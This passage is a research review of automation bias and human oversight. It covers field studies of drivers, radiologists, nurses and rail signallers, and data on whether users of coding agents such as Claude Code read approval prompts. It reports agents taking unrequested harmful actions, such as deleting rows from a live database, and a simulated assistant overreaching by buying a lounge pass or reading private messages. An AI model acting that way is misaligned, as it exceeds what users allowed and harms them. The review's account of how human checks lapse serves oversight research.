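A low average could come from a few people who always reacted to the latest result, so Roth, Waldman and Erev measured how strongly each participant had responded to the previous trial. Those who reacted most were not noticeably more likely to reject the recommendation later. First impressions persisted to some extent, since people who accepted the recommendation in the first two trials tended to accept it more often in the last twenty.

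The researchers wanted to explain two odd results from preventive medicine. In one, patients were less likely to turn up for a repeat colonoscopy when the clinic had booked the appointment by default. Like using the recommended button, having a colonoscopy is usually unpleasant and finds nothing wrong. But a patient may also skip an appointment because she didn't choose the date, so the experiment supports only one of several possible explanations.

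### Can one learning process explain both errors?

The recommended button in this experiment and the "Check" button in the hidden-charge problem from *Click Or Skip* are the same gamble. Compared with the alternative, each yields 1 point less on nine trials in ten and 10 points more on the tenth. Participants chose the check 41% of the time and the recommendation 36% of the time. In both cases people avoided an option that usually gave them slightly fewer points, although skipping the check looks like over-reliance and rejecting the recommendation looks like disuse.

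An operator could therefore learn to make both mistakes with the same program.

| What the operator does | Usual result | Rare result | Habit that a few remembered cases favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks an unmarked case | Loses a minute | Catches an error | Stop checking |
| Follows up an alarm that is usually false | Loses a minute | Averts a danger | Ignore alarms |
| Accepts an AI's answer unread | Saves a minute | Lets an error through | Keep accepting |

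It is hard to say how much this operator trusts the program, because she trusts it too much when it is silent and too little when it gives an alarm. Lee and See (2004) reviewed the research in *Trust in Automation* and concluded that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. The learning account also covers the excessive checking in the driving and hotel problems of *Click Or Skip*.

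But several of the findings above don't fit the idea that people learn each habit only from its own results. If they did, false alarms would make them ignore alarms without affecting what they do when the device is silent. In Dixon's experiment, false alarms also made people rely less on the device's silence, as if they took the false alarms as evidence that the whole device was poor.

The 2015 prediction studies are a bigger problem for the idea that people choose by comparing the errors they remember. Most people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, so comparing errors would usually have led them to choose the model. Instead, participants forgave their own errors more readily than the model's. And in the camouflaged-soldier studies, telling people why the aid might err made them rely on it more, although its record of hits and misses was unchanged.

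The learning account therefore explains more convincingly why people gradually stop taking precautions that rarely help than why they suddenly lose trust in a machine after it makes a mistake. When a mistake is obvious, people also consider what it shows about the machine and compare it with what they expected.

### When people rely on AI too little

In recent experiments, people relied too little on AI even when it was clearly better and they had a chance to learn this. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could decide each case themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. After each case, participants learned whether the decision was correct.

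Most participants saw either no information about the systems' quality or only an accuracy label that some bad systems shared with the good ones. These participants could expect to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so they should always have delegated when three of the ten systems were bad and never when nine were. They delegated 60% of decisions when three were bad and 33% when nine were, which was an adjustment in the right direction but far too small. Participants who had no quality information also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and these beliefs barely improved with experience.

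Another 30 people had one good system and nine bad ones, with labels that identified the good one. They still delegated only 57.7% of decisions and, on average, earned 147 fewer coins than the expected 810 from always delegating. Based on these figures, they were right only about half the time when they decided for themselves.

Small samples can't easily explain this, because a naive sampler who recalled as many of her own decisions as the good system's would delegate nearly nine times in ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

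Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checkers made the same mistake, mainly because they were overconfident. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task advice from an automated aid and advice they believed came from another person. Participants often failed to use good advice from either, so a dislike of machines can't be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues also list past errors, hard-to-interpret output and general discomfort with automation as possible causes of disuse.

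These results are consistent with the evidence that people check too little. In most of these experiments, participants had to look at each case anyway, so following their own judgement took little extra work. An operator who doubts a program's "all clear" has to spend time on a case that she could otherwise let pass. The same person might overrate a judgement she has already formed, but not bother to form one when the program can save her the effort.

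People who work with AI repeatedly can also become good at using it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners over 24 games. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. Their initial answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. As the games went on, teams got better at picking the right suggestion when the two systems disagreed, from 27% to 75% of the time.

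Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong AI answer in 1.7%. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the larger problem, but both rates are low. The rate of failing to adopt a correct answer rose to 64.5% when one of the two AI systems had agreed with the team's wrong answer. These failures count as under-reliance on the correct system, but teams may equally have been relying too much on the other one.

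On other questions, an AI could answer for its team without asking. A wrong answer could lose points and shut the whole team out of the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. When one AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it.

About 73% of muting decisions came later than the best possible moment, and another 18% came too early, by about ten questions out of twenty on average. Teams could not reliably find the best moment because it depended on questions they had not yet heard. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have had they never muted an AI. Muting stopped an AI from answering alone, but teams could still use its suggestions on questions where the humans had the final say.

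## Does checking decline outside the laboratory?

In the late 1990s, most people who bought a new car in Israel chose a more expensive radio with a detachable front panel. The radio was of little use to thieves without the panel, so owners could protect it by taking the panel with them when they parked. Eldad Yechiam, Ido Erev and Greg Barron studied these owners in a 2006 paper. Most owners stopped detaching the panel after two weeks, according to the account of the study in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021).

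Buyers in the showroom knew theft only as a possibility, and they paid for protection. They then learned from experience that leaving the panel in place saved a little effort and almost always did no harm. The description–experience gap predicts this change of mind, which happened over weeks and with people's own property at risk.

It is harder to say whether they were wrong to stop. Suppose that detaching and refitting the panel takes 20 seconds, and that an owner must work 20 hours to replace a stolen radio. Detaching is then worthwhile if thieves would otherwise strike more than once in 3,600 parkings, or about once every three years for someone who parks three times a day. In two weeks, that owner parks 42 times. By the 3/n rule, 42 parkings without a theft rule out only theft rates above about 7%, about 250 times the break-even rate. An owner on a quiet street may have been right to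 stop, but she could not have known that from two weeks without a theft.

Detaching a panel is also a precaution rather than a check, and theft is obvious, so these owners, unlike the accounts clerk, would learn of their mistakes. Some may have stopped because the panel was a nuisance to carry. Others may have reasoned that thieves had given up on such radios, which would be true only as long as enough other owners kept detaching theirs. Plonsky and colleagues give no theft rate that would help decide between these explanations.

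Research has also found that workers often go without protective gear when no supervisor enforces its use, even though they overestimate the danger. These workers resemble the laboratory participants who took the gamble even though they could state the odds correctly.

### Drivers in their first month

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it fails. Ian Reagan and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a field trial of it in 2021. Twenty volunteers each drove a car fitted with cameras for about a month. Ten cars could only adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. The other ten, all Volvos, could also steer to stay in their lane.

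By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while the car was steering, such as taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel when the car was steering as when they drove manually.

The twofold rise is better evidence than the twelvefold difference. Hardly anyone takes both hands off the wheel of a car that isn't steering itself, so almost any hands-off driving with the automation on would produce a large ratio. Drivers also chose when to switch the automation on, and may have done so on easier roads. The twofold rise comes from comparing the same drivers at the start and end of the month, which avoids part of this problem. But there were only ten drivers, they may have been getting used to the cameras as well as the car, and taking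 their hands off the wheel doesn't mean they had stopped watching the road.

Many cars now remind drivers to pay attention. In 2024, researchers from the same two organisations reported on 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot, who drove about 12,000 miles with it. The drivers soon learned to respond to the first reminder before it turned into a stronger warning, and that they could then go back to what they had been doing until the next one. A record of their quick responses would therefore have made them look attentive. Counting clicks on an AI agent's approval prompts has the same problem.

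Drivers' own accounts are no more reliable as a measure. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites a study in which people using partial automation took on more non-driving activities at the wheel over time. Both the recordings and the drivers' reports showed the increase, yet the same drivers said they had become more focused on the road.

In one year of Israel's national records, cars with any of three safety systems tended to have more speeding tickets. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reports that the link held only for cars that also had parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign that someone was prone to violations. They interpreted this as drivers offsetting the extra safety by taking more risks. But one year of records can't show that anyone sped more after getting a system, and speeding is different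 from failing to check a safety system.

### Doctors and nurses with wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in 2023. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
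|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The groups did about equally well with good advice. With bad advice, the inexperienced radiologists got between two and three of the 12 images right on average, and the very experienced ones between five and six.

All the radiologists looked at the images, so they did not skip the check. They either failed to see that the suggestion was wrong or saw something that didn't fit and deferred to the supposed AI. Like the gap in the camouflaged-soldier experiment, these gaps show that the advice influenced people, but not how much weight it deserved. They also don't show how anyone changes with practice, because the experienced radiologists were different people from the less experienced ones. Those five had learned to read mammograms largely without such help, so their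 results may apply poorly to someone who trains with an AI from the first day.

Nurses responded similarly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) is a commentary by researchers who had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases. Participants rated how worried they were about each patient from 1 to 10. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

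The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's best predictions than without help. They did 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones, although nurses working alone handled many of these cases easily. A 100% drop would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger drop would mean that participants worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

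The researchers don't attribute this to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI. In their follow-up analyses, participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers also write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, which conflicts with the mammography result. Five very experienced radiologists and a dozen nurses are too few to resolve that conflict.

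In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in a preprint by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none. The planted errors evidently still misled some trained physicians, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped.

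All of these experiments used far more errors than a good system makes, so they show what happens when advice is wrong better than they show whether patients are worse off overall. Kristina Lång's team studied the overall effect on patients in a much larger Swedish trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other kind, an AI scored the scans for risk, and most of the low-scoring ones were read by only one radiologist. According to results published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary screening group.

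That difference could be due to chance, but it makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. Radiologists read far fewer scans because the hospital had planned it, and the women seem to have been no worse off. The accounts office in the earlier example was in the same position once its program became good enough for the clerk to stop checking. The trial doesn't show whether individual radiologists looked less carefully as the months went by.

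### Losing the skill instead of the habit

If a clerk still checks every invoice but no longer remembers what a genuine delivery note looks like, her detection rate (d in the earlier formula) has fallen.

Something like this may have happened to doctors in Poland. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced an AI to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before the AI was in use, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648.

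The doctors had no AI to rely on in those 648 procedures, so over-reliance in the ordinary sense can't explain the missed adenomas. They may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have got used to searching less actively while the program monitored the screen. The study also compared different patients in different months, and something else may have changed between the two periods.

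If the drop is real, it still matters for checking, because finding a fifth fewer faults raises the break-even fault rate by about a quarter. Someone who has lost skill therefore has more reason to stop checking, which would give her even less practice. This follows from the formula, and Budzyń's team did not observe it.

There is a similar worry in aviation. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, the autopilot switched off and the crew put the aircraft into a stall, from which it never recovered. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the concern that Airbus's protective automation had made pilots too dependent and eroded their skills. They also blame the confusing number of warnings. Pilots who can no longer fly well by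 hand need practice, which watching the autopilot more closely won't provide.

### Rail signallers after five years or more

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 British rail signallers at work, all with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting (ARS). ARS uses the timetable to set routes for trains and to work out priorities when some are late. It doesn't show in advance which route it will set. Signallers watch for poor choices and can set a route themselves before ARS does. They aim to keep delays down, so a mistake usually means a late train.

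A researcher sat with the signallers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. On average, they spent 48% of the time purely on monitoring, 9% intervening, and 22% on unrelated activities such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Nobody left the workstation for more than three minutes. These signallers were still monitoring after years of experience, so long experience does not always bring checking close to zero.

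The share of time that signallers spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%, though, and it varied widely even between signallers at the same workstation at the same time of day. More than half of the monitoring was passive, meaning the signaller was leaning back, and a pilot study had found that some people in this posture might not have been looking at the screens. Still, signallers often intervened after a spell of leaning back, so they must have been taking in some of what was on the screens. They may have watched more closely than usual because somebody was observing them.

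Each signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly than those who intervened most that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to find it predictable and to say that they trusted it. The two groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence. Signallers with a lot of quiet time also found ARS easier to understand. None of the ratings differed between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

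Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical work. But all the signallers used the same system, ARS, and agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, so differing views of its performance could explain little of the variation among them. A study comparing reliable and unreliable versions of ARS might find that reliability matters a great deal.

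The comparisons also covered only 19 signallers, with five to eight in each high or low group. If the researchers compared all 19 statements across monitoring, intervention and quiet time, they would expect about three of the 57 differences to look significant by chance, and they found nine. They observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, and he intervened far more on one day than on the other, although the trains ran smoothly on both. Ninety minutes of observation is therefore evidently too short to reliably identify frequent interveners.

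Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse. Some were probably justified, but nobody judged whether each one improved on what ARS would have done. Signallers who understood ARS better may have left it alone because they knew when it would work well, or they may have felt they understood it because they had stopped questioning it.

### Crashes and missiles

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software never correctly predicted her path. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in such a case, looked up about a second before the impact.

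The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the operator had not been watching the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for lacking an adequate way to deal with their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

After most accidents, it is unclear whether someone failed to look or looked but missed the hazard. In this case, investigators could tell because a camera inside the car had recorded the operator. They could not tell from one trip how her attention had changed over months of driving. Nor could they tell how many of her colleagues also watched their phones without hitting anyone, because trips like that don't lead to an investigation.

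The same applies to larger collections of crashes. Kahn and colleagues report that US road-safety regulators examined nearly a thousand crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot and found that foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts, and the regulators opened a new investigation four months later. The figures show that misuse has killed people more than once, but measuring how common it is would also require knowing how drivers behaved on the far more numerous trips that ended safely. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described one such trip in a 2016 email: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

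Organisations can also encourage or discourage checking. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both can identify targets and fire with or without a person's approval. The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. The Army's training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. On an AEGIS ship, several trained sailors help identify each contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

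During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode. It misidentified the target, and a person approved the engagement. The procedure included this human check, but the crews had learned to react fast and trust the system.

The Navy's approach led to the opposite error. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. The crew would have done better to accept what the system showed.

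These incidents are weak evidence that the Army trained its crews to trust too much and the Navy trained its crews to trust too little. The case about the Navy is especially thin. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's sceptical training with a manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The manual also tells sailors who are short of time to treat an aircraft as hostile if it doesn't send the right identification signal, which doesn't encourage caution. The incidents are also disasters selected from decades in which both systems mostly worked, not a random sample.

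### Which of this shows a decline?

To show that checking declines, researchers need to observe the same people early and late. Few of them have.

| Evidence | What it compares | What it can show about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Car radios | Owners at first and after two weeks | People drop a precaution, though perhaps for good reasons |
| Month-long driving trials | The same drivers early and late | Attention falls within weeks, in small groups |
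| Polish colonoscopies | Detection before and after an AI arrived | A possible loss of skill, not of checking |
| Mammography, nursing and physician experiments | People given right or wrong advice, or with more or less experience | Wrong advice misleads people who are looking |
| Rail signallers | Experienced colleagues with one another | Monitoring can survive for years, at very different levels |
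| Tempe, Autopilot, Patriot and Vincennes | Nothing, since someone chose them for their outcome | How a failure can happen, not how often it does |

The direct evidence for a decline in checking outside the laboratory comes mainly from studies of drivers and covers about a month. It agrees with the laboratory experiments, though the drivers could have been hurt and the students in the experiments could not. No study reviewed here follows radiologists or nurses from their first day with an AI through years of use, so the claim that they gradually stop checking is an inference from other settings.

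### Where experience seems to help

Nordhoff interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot, most of whom also used Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version that also handled city streets. Despite its name, the Beta required constant supervision and made frequent mistakes. Drivers described taking over when they expected it to fail, such as at awkward turns, in bad weather or in heavy traffic. When a new software version arrived, some tested its limits again or stopped using it for a while, which makes sense because a good record with the old version is weak evidence that the new one is reliable.

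These drivers were enthusiasts whom Nordhoff recruited through Tesla forums and social media. She asked them why they took over, so they had little occasion to describe the times when they should have and didn't. But their account fits the behavior of the signallers, who sat up and watched closely around the moments when they might need to step in. In both settings, the automation fails often enough, and visibly enough, for people to learn where it is weak. A radiologist can't learn that way from a program that misses one cancer in 901 unmarked scans.

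Experience can also lead people to keep taking a precaution if the usual result is pleasant. In a nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic, Plonsky and colleagues found that staff use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled once using it also saved them a little time each day. Use stayed high for at least four weeks, about twice as long as most of the Israeli drivers kept detaching their radio panels.

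## Do people review what AI agents ask permission to do?

The makers of coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, can count clicks on approval prompts, whereas researchers had to put cameras in cars to learn what drivers did with partial automation. The click records are very large, but they don't show whether the user read the command before clicking.

Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some other agents ask more selectively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that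 OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks. It also reports that Anthropic and another AI company, Perplexity, both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

Users can avoid the prompts in several ways. They can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, but this takes work to set up and blocks some legitimate tasks. They can click "don't ask again", or write an allow-rule that exempts certain commands from approval. They can turn the prompts off altogether, which programmers call "YOLO mode".

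These shortcuts are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with rules. The post also reports that 62% of users had turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

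### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to the March post and 97% according to the August post, so the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. If users exempt routine commands and the least careful users turn prompts off, users should refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts. But the agent may have improved in those months, and many users were new, so the fall doesn't prove that people became less careful.

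A high approval rate can't show on its own that users click without reading, though Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many do. Suppose reading a prompt takes 10 seconds, and one prompt in 1,000 would destroy a day's work. A user who reads every prompt and spots half of the dangerous ones would approve 99.95% of all prompts, but her reading would save an average of 14 seconds of work per prompt, more than the time it takes.

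A more informative comparison comes from within Claude Code, where the agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. They seem to keep checking where checking often changes the outcome, as the experiments on the frequency of payoffs would predict.

Plans are also written in ordinary language, unlike command prompts, and the user knows best whether the proposed work is what she wants. She may reject a good plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well users catch mistakes.

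Users also seem to regard the details as the agent's job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to identify who made each decision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Most approval prompts concern how to do it, which users usually leave to the agent.

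Programmers say they read some permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Looking more closely is sensible when more could be lost, but users have to pay enough attention to notice which requests are risky.

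A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and, the interviewee said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. These two accounts fit the description–experience gap, because one person learned from uneventful prompts and the other from descriptions of rare disasters.

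These answers probably overstate how careful people are. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Someone who turns off the prompts may still be watching what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study from February, examined how supervision varies with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction.)

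Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The British rail signallers worked in much the same way. Salerno and colleagues' survey gives this interpretation some support. In it, 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary, and 52% said they check the result at the end, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

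The same figures could also mean that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent across turns, the rise from 5% to 9% of turns would increase the share of four-turn sessions with any interruption from 19% to 31%, and more than two-thirds would still have none.

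An experienced user's turns may also contain more actions. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, one instruction from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Task expertise is different from experience with Claude Code, but if turns lengthen similarly with that experience, interruptions per action may not have risen at all.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the interruption rate mainly measures how often people steer the agent.

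An interruption can also come too late. An approval prompt holds a deletion until the user decides, whereas a user who is only watching may have a second or two to stop it. Interrupting late matters less when the user can undo the action. In a separate sample of agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

Part of the pattern may reflect who the experienced users are. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study was published had averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred fewer prompts from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may have changed a default setting they never liked.

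Intervening less can be justified if the agent is getting better. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so these users may have been right to step in less. To find out whether experienced users supervise well, researchers would need to know which harmful actions those users failed to stop, and interruption records don't contain that.

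### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's August post reports an experiment that did measure failures to stop a harmful action, though only for approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, but nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes using planted errors like this, called seeded faults, to find out whether users still check.

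The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% explains few of the misses. If testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have stopped 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Most testers were therefore failing to stop dangerous commands before a long session could have worn them down. They may have formed a habit of approving in earlier work, or they may not have recognised the danger. As with the radiologist's missed tumour, the outcome doesn't show whether the person looked.

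The decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it decided when the command would appear, or how many testers saw it late. People who click quickly get through 50 prompts sooner than people who read them, so the late group may have contained more quick clickers.

If the decline is real, testers may have grown tired, as the name "approval fatigue" suggests, but they could also have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that reading them was a waste of time. A break might not change that belief.

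The post does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, and people who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well. Users refuse only 3% of prompts in ordinary work, which suggests that the testers responded to the danger to some extent, but the users and testers were different people doing different work.

The testers also had little reason to worry, because the code wasn't theirs and a disaster in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. A developer might read more carefully when her own project is at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each session also contained an obviously dangerous command, while real users may go for weeks without seeing one. The experiment could have underestimated or overestimated how many dangerous commands real users catch.

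Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and it had already decided to make auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The post also promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated checks are better than constant approvals. But he notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in content agents read.

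Data from real work point in the same direction as the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work. The rate for auto mode would also look lower if the systems flagged harmless sessions more often in that mode, even if auto mode did nothing to prevent harm.

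Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, because someone examining one important change is in a different position from a tester answering dozens of prompts. But the experiment offers no evidence of how well that person would review the change.

### Would a person catch what the machine misses?

One argument for keeping permission prompts is that a person might notice dangers that an automated check misses. Anthropic reports that testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved.

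| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If their misses had been independent, the combined rate would have been

1 − (910/1,053 × 116/1,053) ≈ 90.5%

The testers were less useful than their overall score implies. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The difference is probably too large to be chance if the cases were independent, but a few hard commands used many times could also produce it. The commands auto mode missed seem to have been hard for people to recognise too.

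If each of the 1,053 sessions had 50 prompts and each prompt took five seconds to answer, the testers would have spent about 73 hours answering prompts, or about 12 hours for each of the six extra catches. In ordinary use, where dangerous commands are much rarer, each extra catch would take far longer.

Even six may be too many to expect. The calculation combines auto mode with people who worked without it. If they knew a machine had already screened the commands, they might check less, as Skitka's students did when an aid helped them watch the gauges. The prevalence effect could also lower their catch rate, because few of the remaining commands would be dangerous.

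*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared people who reviewed everything with people who reviewed only what a machine passed on to them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for ("overreach"), such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

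One group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the overreach. For a second group, a model had already approved eight of the actions. That group decided on the other ten and approved 46.1% of the overreach. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Seven of the second group's ten prompts were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for the first group. The second group also spent more time on each prompt, about 12 seconds on average compared with eight. Despite these advantages, it did no better. The experiment therefore gives no clear sign that screening made people careless, and no sign that a shorter list of more suspicious actions made them better at refusing.

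Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. Those who decided on every action refused about 60% of the overreach and only about 6% of the necessary actions. They reviewed a short list of actions in which overreach was common, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Some of the overreach they approved was also reasonable. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. They approved only 32% of the other six overreach actions.

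### Deciding in advance

A user could avoid most prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Each participant in Yan's third group set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of the overreach when it came up.

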